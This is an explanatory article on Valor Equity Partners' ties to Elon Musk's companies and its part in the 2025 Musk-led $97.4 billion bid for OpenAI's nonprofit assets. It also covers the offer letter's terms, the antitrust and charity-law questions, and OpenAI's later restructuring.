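# Valor Equity Partners and the 2025 Musk Consortium Bid for OpenAI

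## Valor Equity Partners and its stakes in Musk's companies

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.375 billion for all the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Valor Equity Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, was one of the bidders. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, has backed Musk since PayPal. At the time of the offer, Valor already owned part of xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI.

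Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. Large AI models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the charity set up a for-profit business that its board controlled. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first backers, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The charity would give up its control in exchange for shares, and OpenAI was still working out what that control was worth when the bid arrived. Musk had left the board in 2018 and had been suing OpenAI since 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose.

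### The firm and its founder

The best single source on Valor is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus SpaceX filed on June 3, 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board, founded Valor in 2001 after running an earlier Chicago private equity firm called MG Capital. He is still Valor's chief executive and chief investment officer. The management company appears in the offer letter under its legal name, Valor Management LLC.

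A private equity firm mostly invests money that institutions and rich families commit to its funds. It buys stakes in companies and takes a yearly fee plus a share of any profit. Valor managed $17.5 billion in August 2024, according to the investor directory F4 Fund, which is less authoritative than a securities filing but has the figure closest in date to the bid. Its newest flagship fund at that point had raised $2.35 billion. The total Valor managed was less than a fifth of the offer it joined six months later, and much of that money was presumably tied up in companies it already owned. Valor could not have paid for more than a small part of OpenAI without raising new money.

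By June 2026, SpaceX put Valor's assets at more than $55 billion. Much of the growth probably comes from the steep rise in SpaceX's own value over the same period.

Susan Pulliam, Corrie Driebusch and Becky Peterson traced Gracias's long and profitable history with Musk in a spring 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Before Valor, Gracias had a fund that tripled the money it put into PayPal. Musk then invited Valor's funds to invest in Tesla, SpaceX, the solar installer SolarCity, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and the brain-implant company Neuralink. According to testimony in a shareholder lawsuit over Musk's Tesla pay, the result was "dynastic" wealth for Gracias and billions of dollars in profit for Valor.

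Gracias also helped oversee several of these companies. He was a Tesla director from 2007 to 2021 and served for eight of those years as lead independent director, the board member whose job is to counterbalance management. He was a SolarCity director from 2012 to 2016. He joined SpaceX's board in October 2010, according to the company's filing, which is a safer source than the Journal's report that he joined in 2008. He joined the boards of Neuralink and The Boring Company in May 2026, well after the bid.

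Gracias once lent his friend Musk $1 million and testified that he could not recall whether he had charged interest. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, dates the loan to Tesla's early days, when the carmaker was close to bankruptcy, which suggests 2008. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Gracias helped him cut its payroll by 80%. In 2025 he joined Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, led its cost-cutting at the Social Security Administration, and resigned in July.

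### What Valor owned when the bid was made

xAI named Valor among its investors when it announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, and again when it announced a second $6 billion that December. Those were its Series B and Series C, each series being a batch of preferred shares sold at one price. Series B eventually brought in $7.0 billion. Apart from an earlier series sold at $1 a share, they were the only preferred stock that xAI had outstanding at the end of 2024, so they are where Valor's stake at the time of the bid most likely came from.

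The size of Valor's xAI stake is known only roughly. According to documents seen by the Journal's reporters, Valor had invested $1.15 billion in xAI between 2024 and the spring of 2025, and $3.2 billion in SpaceX since 2008. If all the xAI money went into the two big rounds, Valor supplied about 9% of what they raised. That is a large investment in a direct competitor of OpenAI, the company Valor was offering to buy. SpaceX, in which Valor had invested more, was not part of the consortium.

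Some of this money belonged to people who had invested through Valor. Around the time the article appeared, Gracias had offered outside investors $1 billion of exposure to Musk's private companies: $750 million in SpaceX shares and $250 million in xAI shares. The buyers got interests in a limited partnership that held the shares, not the shares themselves. This suited SpaceX, because a private company with 2,000 "holders of record" has to disclose its finances much as a listed one does, and a partnership with many investors is listed as one shareholder.

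It suited Valor as well. To Vima gives the terms:

- Each investor had to manage at least $50 million in assets and put in at least $1 million.
- Valor charged 1% a year, about $10 million on the full amount.
- Valor would also take 20% of the profit if SpaceX shares rose by more than 8% a year. Should the $750 million of SpaceX stock double fast enough, that would come to roughly $150 million.
- UBS, the bank that marketed the deal and also serves as a private banker to Musk, received a placement fee and a part of Valor's performance fee.

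The article does not give an exact date for the sale, which could have happened shortly before or after the bid. Either way, Valor was earning fees in this period from its access to shares that Musk's circle controlled. Good relations with that circle were worth a lot to the firm, apart from any return on OpenAI.

### The chip leases

Valor's largest dealings with xAI began eight months after the bid. On October 12, 2025, the xAI subsidiary CTC signed an agreement with Valor over computing hardware, which Roytburg identifies as the graphics processors that run xAI's data centers. Two more agreements followed, in January and April 2026.

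Each lease is a sale-leaseback. CTC sells equipment to Valor for cash up front, then leases it back in exchange for regular payments, which run over five years for the third lease. xAI gets money for expansion without selling shares, and Valor gets a stream of income. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries has guaranteed CTC's debt.

The three leases commit CTC to pay Valor $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million over their full terms, a total of $20.2 billion. SpaceX reported that its subsidiaries paid $885 million of this in 2025 and another $1,917 million in the first four months of 2026.

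Not all of that is profit, since Valor first had to pay for the hardware. SpaceX's accounts allow a rough estimate for the first lease, the only one running in 2025. At the end of that year, CTC owed $4,507 million on it, after paying $885 million and accruing $66 million in interest. These figures imply that Valor advanced about $5.3 billion, for which it will collect $7.0 billion. The $1.7 billion difference has to cover Valor's cost of funds and the risk that the chips are worth little at the end of the lease. In its account of the deals, SpaceX names only Valor and its affiliates as the lessor and does not say how much of the $5.3 billion came from Valor's funds and how much from lenders or other investors.

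SpaceX recorded the first two transactions as "failed" sale-leasebacks. Under accounting rules, a transaction counts as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the asset, which does not happen when the seller leases it back for most of its useful life. SpaceX therefore kept the chips on its books and recorded the cash from Valor as debt, which totaled $9.0 billion by March 31, 2026. In substance, Valor is a lender and the chips are its collateral. Roytburg writes that the auditor, PwC, forced this treatment on the company. The notes to the accounts record the treatment but contain no hint of a dispute.

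Roytburg interviewed two governance specialists, who both sharply criticized the leases. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors called them "deeply troubling" and the worst related-party deal she had seen. Robert Willens of Columbia Business School noted that SpaceX promises its contracts with Tesla are on terms no less favorable than an unrelated party would get, but makes no such promise about Valor. He thought the payments might amount to a "disguised dividend" for an insider. Both also noted that SpaceX does not disclose whether Gracias recused himself when the board approved the deals.

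The last point is fair. The missing sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, because SpaceX also omits it when describing xAI's contracts with Tesla. SpaceX seems to include the sentence for contracts it made itself and omit it for those it acquired with xAI, which include Valor's leases. Roytburg's inference that xAI needed SpaceX's guarantee because it could not borrow on its own credit also doesn't fit the first lease well. X.AI Corp., part of xAI, was guaranteeing some of CTC's obligations under that lease before SpaceX owned either of them. xAI did pay a high rate to borrow, though, at 12.5% in June 2025. We would need the full payment schedule to tell whether Valor's terms were generous or harsh by comparison.

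These leases all date from after the February 2025 bid. They show how much closer Valor and xAI later became, but not what Valor stood to gain when the bid was made.

### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

xAI raised two more rounds after the bid, Series D and Series E, and named Valor among the investors again when it announced the second of them in January 2026. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI and paid largely in its own stock. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or about 0.72 of one after SpaceX split its stock five for one in May. SpaceX then sold shares to the public at $135 each, as it confirmed in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), with trading due to start on June 12. At that price one old xAI share was worth about $97, so the return depended heavily on when an investor had bought.

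| xAI series | Price per share | Sold before the bid? | Value at the listing price, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $11.97 | Yes | 8.1 |
| C | $21.65 | Yes | 4.5 |
| D | $36.56 | No | 2.6 |
| E | $75.46 | No | 1.3 |

Just before the listing, Valor's vehicles held 503.4 million SpaceX shares. SpaceX does not separate the shares that began as xAI stock from those that Valor bought as SpaceX stock, and the vehicles' names do little to distinguish them. If Valor spent its $1.15 billion on xAI's Series B and C, it would have received between 53 and 96 million xAI shares, depending on how it split the money between the two rounds. The merger would have turned these into 38 to 69 million SpaceX shares, or 8% to 14% of Valor's total. Most of the rest must be SpaceX stock that Valor bought over many years, with some from the later xAI rounds.

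Press accounts of Valor's SpaceX stake differ because some count only Class A shares and others count both classes. Valor's 503.4 million shares were 7.3% of the Class A stock, which Roytburg treats as 7.3% of the company. SpaceX also has 5.6 billion Class B shares, nearly all of them Musk's, each with ten votes. Counting both classes, Valor owned about 4% of the company, the figure given in Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026), and held less than 1% of the votes. The holding was worth $68 billion at $135 a share and would have been worth $106 billion at the peak of $211, which the shares reached within days. It would have been worth about half that peak value by August 4, when Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026) reported that the price had fallen by roughly 50%.

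These sums are not Gracias's personal fortune, although headlines have treated them that way. Thirty separate partnerships and companies hold the shares. Some are Valor's ordinary funds, such as the three vehicles of its sixth flagship fund, which together hold 34 million shares. SpaceX attributes the whole block to Gracias because, under securities rules, a person who controls how shares are voted or sold counts as an owner. He formally disclaims ownership beyond his own financial interest, which would consist of whatever he has invested himself and his part of Valor's fees and profit shares. SpaceX does not quantify that interest. The rest belongs to Valor's clients and anyone else with a share in the vehicles.

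## The offer letter and the problem of a rival as buyer

On February 10, 2025, the lawyer Marc Toberoff emailed a four-page letter of intent to the ten directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. A letter of intent proposes the main terms of a deal before anyone signs a binding contract. Toberoff also represented Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He announced the offer to the press the same day, and OpenAI (2025) alleges in its later counterclaims against Musk that he gave the Wall Street Journal the letter before it reached the board. *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the full text became public two days after Toberoff sent it, when OpenAI's lawyers filed it as an exhibit in the lawsuit.

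### The bidders

Toberoff (2025) wrote for a consortium of seven named investors "and others":

- X.AI Corp., Musk's AI company
- Baron Capital Group, the investment firm of Ron Baron, which has large holdings in Tesla and SpaceX, according to Tech Edition (2025)
- Valor Management LLC
- Atreides Management, another investment firm
- Vy Fund III, a fund of Vy Capital in Dubai
- Emanuel Capital Management, the investment vehicle of Ari Emanuel, chief executive of the talent company Endeavor
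- Eight Partners VC, better known as 8VC, the venture capital firm of Joe Lonsdale

Like Valor, consortium member Vy had a long history of backing Musk. It first invested in SpaceX in 2016 and helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter, according to *Elon Musk’s quietest investor has built a $40B SpaceX stake* (Stanciuc, 2026). The "others" remain unidentified. Musk had also approached Mark Zuckerberg, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter, according to a court filing that Fortune (2025) described.

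It is not clear that Musk signed the letter either. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*, reported that he did, but Musk's name does not appear in the typed text of the filed copy. The letter closes with Toberoff's name, followed by four signature blocks headed "[BUYER]" with no typed names or titles, although Toberoff had listed seven buyers. OpenAI alleges that someone signed on behalf of Baron's fund, which could mean only that Toberoff wrote on its behalf. Handwriting would not show up in the typed text, so Musk or anyone else could still have signed. Most likely, Toberoff sent the letter as the group's lawyer and left the blocks for the buyers to fill in later.

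Valor's documented part is small. The letter and Toberoff's press statement, quoted in Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025), both list Valor Management LLC. No one has disclosed how much Valor would have paid, or whether it committed any money. Listing the management company doesn't settle this, because most of the money Valor invests sits in its funds. Vy, by contrast, listed a specific fund.

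Lonsdale declined Bloomberg's request for comment, and the other named investors, including Valor, did not immediately respond, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Altman Says ‘No Thank You’ to Musk-Led Group’s OpenAI Bid*. Gracias does not appear to have spoken publicly about the bid since.

The consortium may never have set a fixed sum for each member. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Baron said on CNBC that he had committed $5 million, or about 0.005% of the price. The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman* describes the April 2026 court testimony of Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money. Birchall said he called each prospective investor, mentioned only the total, and then referred them to lawyers. If so, Valor showed interest before anyone asked it for a specific amount. This evidence is shaky, however, because Birchall was answering the judge's questions with the jury out of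 the room, and Swift (2026) reported that the judge decided the next day to strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it.

### What they offered

The bidders wanted to buy all of the nonprofit's assets, not the nonprofit itself. The UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz explained to Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, that only another nonprofit could own OpenAI, Inc., but that a charity can sell what it owns, as many nonprofit hospitals have done. The asset that mattered was control of OpenAI's for-profit business. In their valuation, the bidders assumed that OpenAI had described that control accurately in public. A sale would have left the charity with a great deal of cash that it had to spend on a charitable mission. Microsoft and the other investors would presumably have kept their interests in a business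 with a new controlling owner.

The letter offered approximately $97,375,000,000. The bidders based this price on a "limited review" of OpenAI's past results and on projections "available to Buyer to date", but did not identify the projections. OpenAI alleges that it had never published projections or given any to the named investors, and that none of those investors had done due diligence, the inspection of books, contracts and staff that comes before a purchase. Perhaps the bidders used figures from the press, which would be weak support for such a large offer.

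The bidders expected to pay entirely in cash, and the deal would not depend on loans from third parties. The second term has some value to a seller, because a buyer whose offer depends on a bank loan can walk away if the bank refuses. But it covers only debt and does not show that the bidders had the money. The letter contains no proof of funds and no breakdown of who would pay what.

The bidders could have withdrawn even if they had the financing. The proposal was subject to due diligence "satisfactory to Buyer in its sole discretion", and the final price and terms depended on a contract that the two sides had yet to negotiate. The bidders could have spent weeks inspecting OpenAI and then lowered the price or left, owing nothing but their own expenses. Much of this is normal, because a letter of intent usually leaves the buyer free to withdraw, and no careful investor would commit $97 billion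 before seeing the accounts. The lack of any evidence of financing is harder to excuse in an offer this large, especially when the price was several times all the assets Valor managed.

By countersigning the letter, OpenAI would have taken on more obligations than the bidders did. It would have agreed to open its books and to make reasonable efforts to run the business "in the ordinary course consistent with past practices". At the time it was planning its restructuring and was reportedly close to a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, and the bidders could have argued that neither was in the ordinary course. How firmly these clauses would have bound OpenAI is debatable, since the letter also leaves the parties' rights and obligations in the transaction to the later contract. OpenAI could also end the arrangement at any time by declining in writing, and nothing in the letter stopped it from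 talking to other buyers.

The letter would lapse on May 10, 2025, unless the parties signed a contract or OpenAI refused the offer before then. The bidders expected to close within 30 days of finishing their due diligence. Any dispute would go to a court in Texas, where Musk lives, although OpenAI is in San Francisco and his existing lawsuit was in California.

### The missing promise on safety

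In public, Musk gave a loftier reason for the bid. He said he wanted OpenAI to return to being "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was", and added, "We will make sure that happens" (SiliconANGLE, *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI*, 2025). Yet the letter does not mention safety, open source or OpenAI's mission.

The seller was a charity, and its directors have a duty to its mission. Few things seem more likely to have interested them than a commitment to publish OpenAI's models, or to keep some independent check on their safety. A defender of the bid could answer that a letter of intent deals with price and process, and that promises about safety belong in the final contract, but the bidders could have made such a commitment in one paragraph.

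xAI also had no record that could substitute for a promise. OpenAI's counterclaims cite a 2024 study of risk management at AI companies in which xAI scored zero out of five because it had "barely published anything" on the subject. xAI was less than two years old at that point, and the score seems to reflect its disclosures more than its conduct.

Toberoff gave a second public reason, that the charity should get a fair price for giving up control. The letter fits this aim better, since it does offer a large sum. But the public statements went further than the letter, which doesn't commit the group to matching or exceeding higher bids, or even to considering it. Law360 quotes Toberoff as saying the group was "prepared to consider matching or exceeding higher bids". In the Journal's version, which OpenAI quotes, the group was "prepared to match or exceed" them.

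### What a competitor could have seen

Due diligence is riskier when the buyer has other uses for the information, as xAI did. xAI's chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT, and the Journal reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI after a deal.

Under the letter, OpenAI would have given the buyers and their representatives access to "any assets, facilities, equipment, books, and records", and to particular employees on reasonable request. The attached terms add an audit, a full legal and tax review covering the for-profit companies too, and detailed discussions with management. The buyers also wanted to study what drove OpenAI's revenue growth and its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization).

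At an AI company, such records would probably cover the prices that large customers pay, contracts for computing power, researchers' salaries and plans for new models. A competitor could use them to undercut prices or hire away staff. A broad reading of "any assets" might also include source code and model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, although ordinary due diligence would seldom include them.

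The request was more sensitive because Toberoff, the lawyer running the bid, was also opposing OpenAI in a lawsuit that a complete legal review would naturally cover. OpenAI alleges that Baron, in his CNBC interview, suggested the point of the bid was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. This is an opponent's summary of the interview, but the access clause would have been well suited to that purpose.

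Competitors do buy each other, and their lawyers have standard ways of handling the problem:

- A confidentiality agreement lets the buyer use the information only to assess the deal, and makes it return or destroy everything if the deal fails.
- A "clean team", often made up of outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, reads the sensitive material and gives the buyer's managers only summaries.
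- The seller holds back its most sensitive records, such as customer prices and technical plans, until late in the process or until the deal closes.
- A non-solicitation clause stops the buyer from recruiting the seller's staff for a set period.

These measures protect the buyer too, because competitors that share prices or plans before a merger closes can break antitrust law.

The letter has no confidentiality clause, and its only limits on access are reasonable notice, normal business hours and the word "customary". Two standard clauses could also have weakened a promise of confidentiality. One replaces any earlier agreement between the parties about the transaction, which might include a confidentiality agreement. The other cancels everything except the clause on expenses once the letter ends, so a confidentiality clause in the letter would have lapsed just when OpenAI needed it.

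The bidders' best defense is that such access is customary. No one buys a company this size without seeing its books, and the confidentiality agreement is often a separate document that the seller supplies before opening its files. OpenAI could have refused to show anything until the bidders signed one, so the omission doesn't prove that they meant to spy. Still, a competitor hoping to win over a board has good reason to raise confidentiality first, and OpenAI had grounds for suspicion. It alleges that in 2023, while Musk was quietly setting up xAI, his lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI. When OpenAI asked for customary restrictions on their use, the lawyer allegedly warned that OpenAI would "regret this conversation".

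xAI has guarded its own information closely. It later sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and the court had dismissed the case twice by July 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

Valor would have made the usual safeguards harder to apply. It doesn't develop AI models, so on its own it might have been treated as an ordinary financial buyer, but it had invested roughly $1 billion in xAI by that spring. Keeping xAI's engineers from seeing the files would have achieved little if Valor's partners could read them and then advise xAI. The restrictions would have had to cover Valor as well, and perhaps other members with money in Musk's companies, which would have left few people in the consortium free to study what they were buying. None of this was tested, because OpenAI's board unanimously refused the offer on February 14 (Ghaffary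 and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*).

In the November 2024 version of his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to drive out rivals, including xAI, by "extracting promises from investors not to fund them". If that was true, a firm like Valor could not easily have backed both OpenAI and xAI, and buying the nonprofit's assets would have been one of its few ways to invest in OpenAI.

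OpenAI denied the allegation, though its one-word response covered a paragraph that contained several other allegations. Some evidence from the trial supports the allegation. In one message, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to ask Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe to buy OpenAI shares "under the condition of not investing in AGI/big model competitors". techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* reproduces the message from The Verge's coverage. It shows that Brockman considered such a condition for at least one investor, but not that Collison accepted it or that OpenAI ever aimed it at xAI.

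### Merger review

Even if the board had accepted the offer, the sale would have needed clearance from several authorities. Horwitz told Goldman that the relevant state attorneys general and the courts would be involved in a charity's sale of assets on this scale. For OpenAI, the relevant states were California and Delaware.

Federal antitrust agencies would almost certainly have reviewed the deal also. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large purchase must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days before closing. If the agencies have concerns, they can issue a "second request" for documents, which pauses the waiting period until both sides comply and can add many months. The bidders' plan to close within 30 days of due diligence was realistic only if the agencies found little to investigate.

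Antitrust regulators would probably have found a problem with a merger between xAI and OpenAI, because the Clayton Act forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition and the two companies competed directly. xAI's best defense was its small size. Musk testified at the 2026 trial that xAI had "very small market share" and was only "technically" a competitor, as The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand* reported.

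A merger may be presumed illegal even if one company has a small market share, when the other is very large. Under the guidelines in force in 2025, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it creates a company with more than 30% of a market and raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, by more than 100 points. The increase is twice the product of the two companies' shares. With hypothetical shares of the chatbot market of 60% for OpenAI and 1% for xAI, the increase would be 2 × 60 × 1 = 120 points. The actual result would depend on how the agencies defined the market, and the companies could try to rebut the presumption.

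Musk's own lawsuit would have made it harder for xAI to persuade antitrust agencies that buying OpenAI would not harm competition. The suit, in which xAI was a plaintiff, accused Microsoft and OpenAI of having a "monopoly, or near so" in generative AI.

A small xAI stake with no say in OpenAI's decisions would have raised fewer concerns than a full merger. If xAI had dropped out, the purchase would have looked more like a financial one, although Valor would still have held shares in xAI and part of the controlling interest in OpenAI. The bidders left the structure of the deal for later and mentioned regulators only in a phrase about "any necessary consents or approvals". They did not offer to pay OpenAI a fee if regulators blocked the purchase, or to sell any part of xAI to win approval, though a seller might demand either from a competitor.

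## OpenAI's refusal and the price of the nonprofit's stake

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the offer the day it arrived. He posted "no thank you" on X and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the bid. Musk replied "Swindler", according to *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* in the AI newsletter Obsolete. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also told staff the board wanted nothing to do with the "supposed 'bid'".

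Altman had no authority to refuse on the charity's behalf. He was one of its ten directors, and Horwitz told Goldman that the decision belonged to the whole board. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a center on nonprofit law at UCLA, said the next day in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Emergency pod* that his reply was probably a slip. Altman also ran the business that was about to take over the charity's rights, so the board was supposed to decide at arm's length from him.

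On February 14, OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, announced that OpenAI was "not for sale" and that the directors had unanimously rejected Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". Neowin's *OpenAI's board unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover offer* quotes a letter that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, sent to Toberoff the same day. Savitt argued that the offer was "not a bid at all", because Musk had added new conditions in a court filing two days earlier, and that even the original proposal was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission.

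Neither Taylor, in his statement, nor Savitt, in the published passages of his letter, disputed the price. The board's counsel, Andrew Nussbaum, had already explained why the price might not matter. Ghaffary and Metz quote him as saying that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission, and that a competitor could not decide what served that mission.

### Why a charity may refuse the highest price

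Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control for cash must seek the best price they can reasonably get, because the sale ends the shareholders' stake in the company. OpenAI, Inc. is a charity with no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They were free to keep control of OpenAI if they thought this served that purpose better than $97 billion in cash would. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told Bloomberg that the board was on "perfectly solid footing to say no".

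Directors have much less freedom once they decide to give up the assets. The law dedicates a charity's assets to charitable purposes, so handing them to private owners for less than they are worth in effect gives away charitable money. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, warned in December 2024 that the restructuring would have to pass the state's "entire fairness" test. Courts use this demanding test when insiders have interests on both sides of a deal, and it covers the price and how the parties reached it.

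OpenAI's board was refusing to sell control to Musk while planning to give it up to OpenAI's own business. In Chan Loui's view, announcing that plan obliged the directors to consider unsolicited offers, but not to accept them. They could weigh the money, the effect on the charity's purpose and whether the bidders were credible. Four days is a short time for that analysis, but a quick refusal was easy to defend because the letter offered no proof of financing and the bidding group included a direct competitor.

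### How a rejected bid could still matter

Under the December 2024 plan, independent financial advisers would set a fair value on the rights that the nonprofit was to exchange for shares. These rights, none of which had a market price, included control of the business, the claim on profits above the investors' caps, and the nonprofit's own capped stake.

According to Obsolete, The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025, before the bid, the Financial Times put the stake at around $30 billion, with the final price still undecided. The advocacy group Public Citizen had told both attorneys general that the nonprofit's assets should total "well north of $30 billion".

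The consortium was offering about three times as much. Chan Loui told Goldman that this "sets a floor", since OpenAI would have to explain why the assets were worth less or why its own plan was better for the charity. A larger stake for the nonprofit would also dilute OpenAI's other investors and leave less equity to offer new ones. Valor had invested in xAI, a rival of OpenAI, so it could have gained even from a failed bid if OpenAI then had trouble raising money.

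"Floor" is too strong a word, however, because no rule required the attorneys general to treat the offer as a minimum. They also had good reason to discount a price that nobody had committed to pay. A competitor may also pay more than fair market value because absorbing a rival has extra value to it.

In January 2025, Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, asked the attorneys general to open the nonprofit's stake to outside bidders. He argued that only an auction would get the charity the maximum value, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. OpenAI dismissed the request as "lawfare", Deccan Herald (2025) reported. Toberoff's argument had lacked a buyer and a price, and the consortium provided both when it made its bid a month later.

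Toberoff talked publicly about matching or exceeding higher bids, which added to the pressure because it implied that OpenAI could not end the contest by slightly raising its own figure. But his statements did not bind the group, so the directors did not have to give them much weight.

Control of a company is hard to price even without a hostile bidder. Obsolete notes that buyers typically pay a premium of 20% to 30% for control, and sometimes as much as 70%. It estimates that control of OpenAI could be worth $60 billion to $210 billion. That range is too wide to show whether $97.4 billion was fair. The estimate also applies the premium to the whole company, although buyers normally pay it only on the shares they acquire. Michael Dorff, another UCLA specialist, told the newsletter that if artificial general intelligence were five years away, control could be worth "almost infinite amounts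 of money".

### Comparing the bid with OpenAI's valuations

The $97.375 billion was a cash price for everything the nonprofit owned, including control. OpenAI's headline valuations instead cover the whole business, including the parts that belong to Microsoft, employees and other investors, and are based on the price that investors pay for a small part of it.

| Figure | What it measures | The bid as a percentage of it |
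|---|---|---|
| $157 billion, October 2024 | The whole business, at the price of that month's funding round | 62% |
| $260 billion, spring 2025 | The whole business before the new money in the next round | 37% |
| $300 billion, spring 2025 | The same business including $40 billion of new money | 32% |
| About $130 billion, October 2025 | The nonprofit's shares alone, with control kept separately | 75% |

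The bid looks generous compared with the $157 billion at which investors had just valued the whole of OpenAI, since the consortium was offering 62% of that for the nonprofit's part. But by the time of the bid, newspapers were already reporting the terms of the SoftBank round, which valued the company higher. Chan Loui thought $97.4 billion might be a good price if OpenAI was worth about $156 billion, but was unsure it was enough if the company was worth $260 billion.

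The last figure in the table doesn't show that the charity gained $33 billion by refusing Musk. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* gives the nonprofit's share after the restructuring as about 26%. OpenAI valued that share at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Musk offered cash for all the nonprofit's rights, which would have left it with no say over OpenAI. In October it received shares, which can lose value, and it kept control, which the $130 billion doesn't include.

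Whether the offer was fair depends on what buyers and sellers knew when it was made, so still later valuations are a worse test of it. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and 26% of that would be $222 billion. Nobody could have sold at that price in February 2025. Part of the increase is money that investors have put in since, and new shares may have reduced the nonprofit's percentage. The nonprofit could also have invested $97 billion in cash and earned a return on it.

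### From the refusal to the restructuring

The bid did not stop OpenAI from raising money. On March 31, seven weeks later, the company announced the $40 billion round at the $300 billion valuation that newspapers had reported before the bid. To receive all of the money, it had to complete the restructuring by the end of the year.

In mid-April OpenAI still planned to remove the nonprofit from control. On May 5 it dropped that plan. The for-profit business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it and hold a large block of its shares.

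Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers explained the decision to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) credited the board's deliberation, talks with civic leaders and discussions with both attorneys general. Jennings's office later gave much the same account, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both sides had reasons to prefer this version, since the attorneys general could take credit for the result and OpenAI was unlikely to credit Musk while he was suing it.

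OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out Bonta's terms. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the new company's directors, and it can also remove them. Any sale of the company or its main assets requires the nonprofit's approval, and the nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. A future bidder for OpenAI would therefore still need the nonprofit's consent, as the consortium did.

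On price, Bonta relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In these documents, neither office put a value on the nonprofit's old rights.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because the nonprofit has never visibly imposed its values on the business. If he is right, the nonprofit received 26% of the shares and little else, and a cash offer that paid for control looks better. Toberoff called the outcome a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That description is hard to reconcile with Delaware's review,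 which had lasted more than a year.

### Did the bid raise the nonprofit's share?

The nonprofit's expected stake rose in value from $37.5 billion in October 2024 to about $130 billion a year later. Nearly all of that rise came from OpenAI's higher valuation. A 25% share of a $500 billion company is worth $125 billion, so the increase in the nonprofit's share from 25% to 26% accounts for only about $5 billion of the $92.5 billion rise.

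The Financial Times figure allows for a larger effect from the bid. The $30 billion it reported in January 2025 was 19% of OpenAI at its last valuation, or 10% at the $300 billion then under discussion. If that was the actual plan, the stake later grew by 7 to 16 percentage points, worth roughly $35 billion to $80 billion at the October valuation. Both starting points come from press reports of unfinished plans, so neither can establish whether the bid had an effect.

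The bid was also one of several pressures on OpenAI. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, four months before the offer, and Bonta's office was asking about the value of OpenAI's assets by December (The Markup, 2025). In April 2025, more than fifty organizations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion (Economic Security Project, *Civic leaders ask the AG to halt OpenAI’s for-profit conversion*, 2025). Later that month, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, urged both attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025). These appeals came much closer to the May decision than the bid did, and the attorneys general had the legal power to block the plan.

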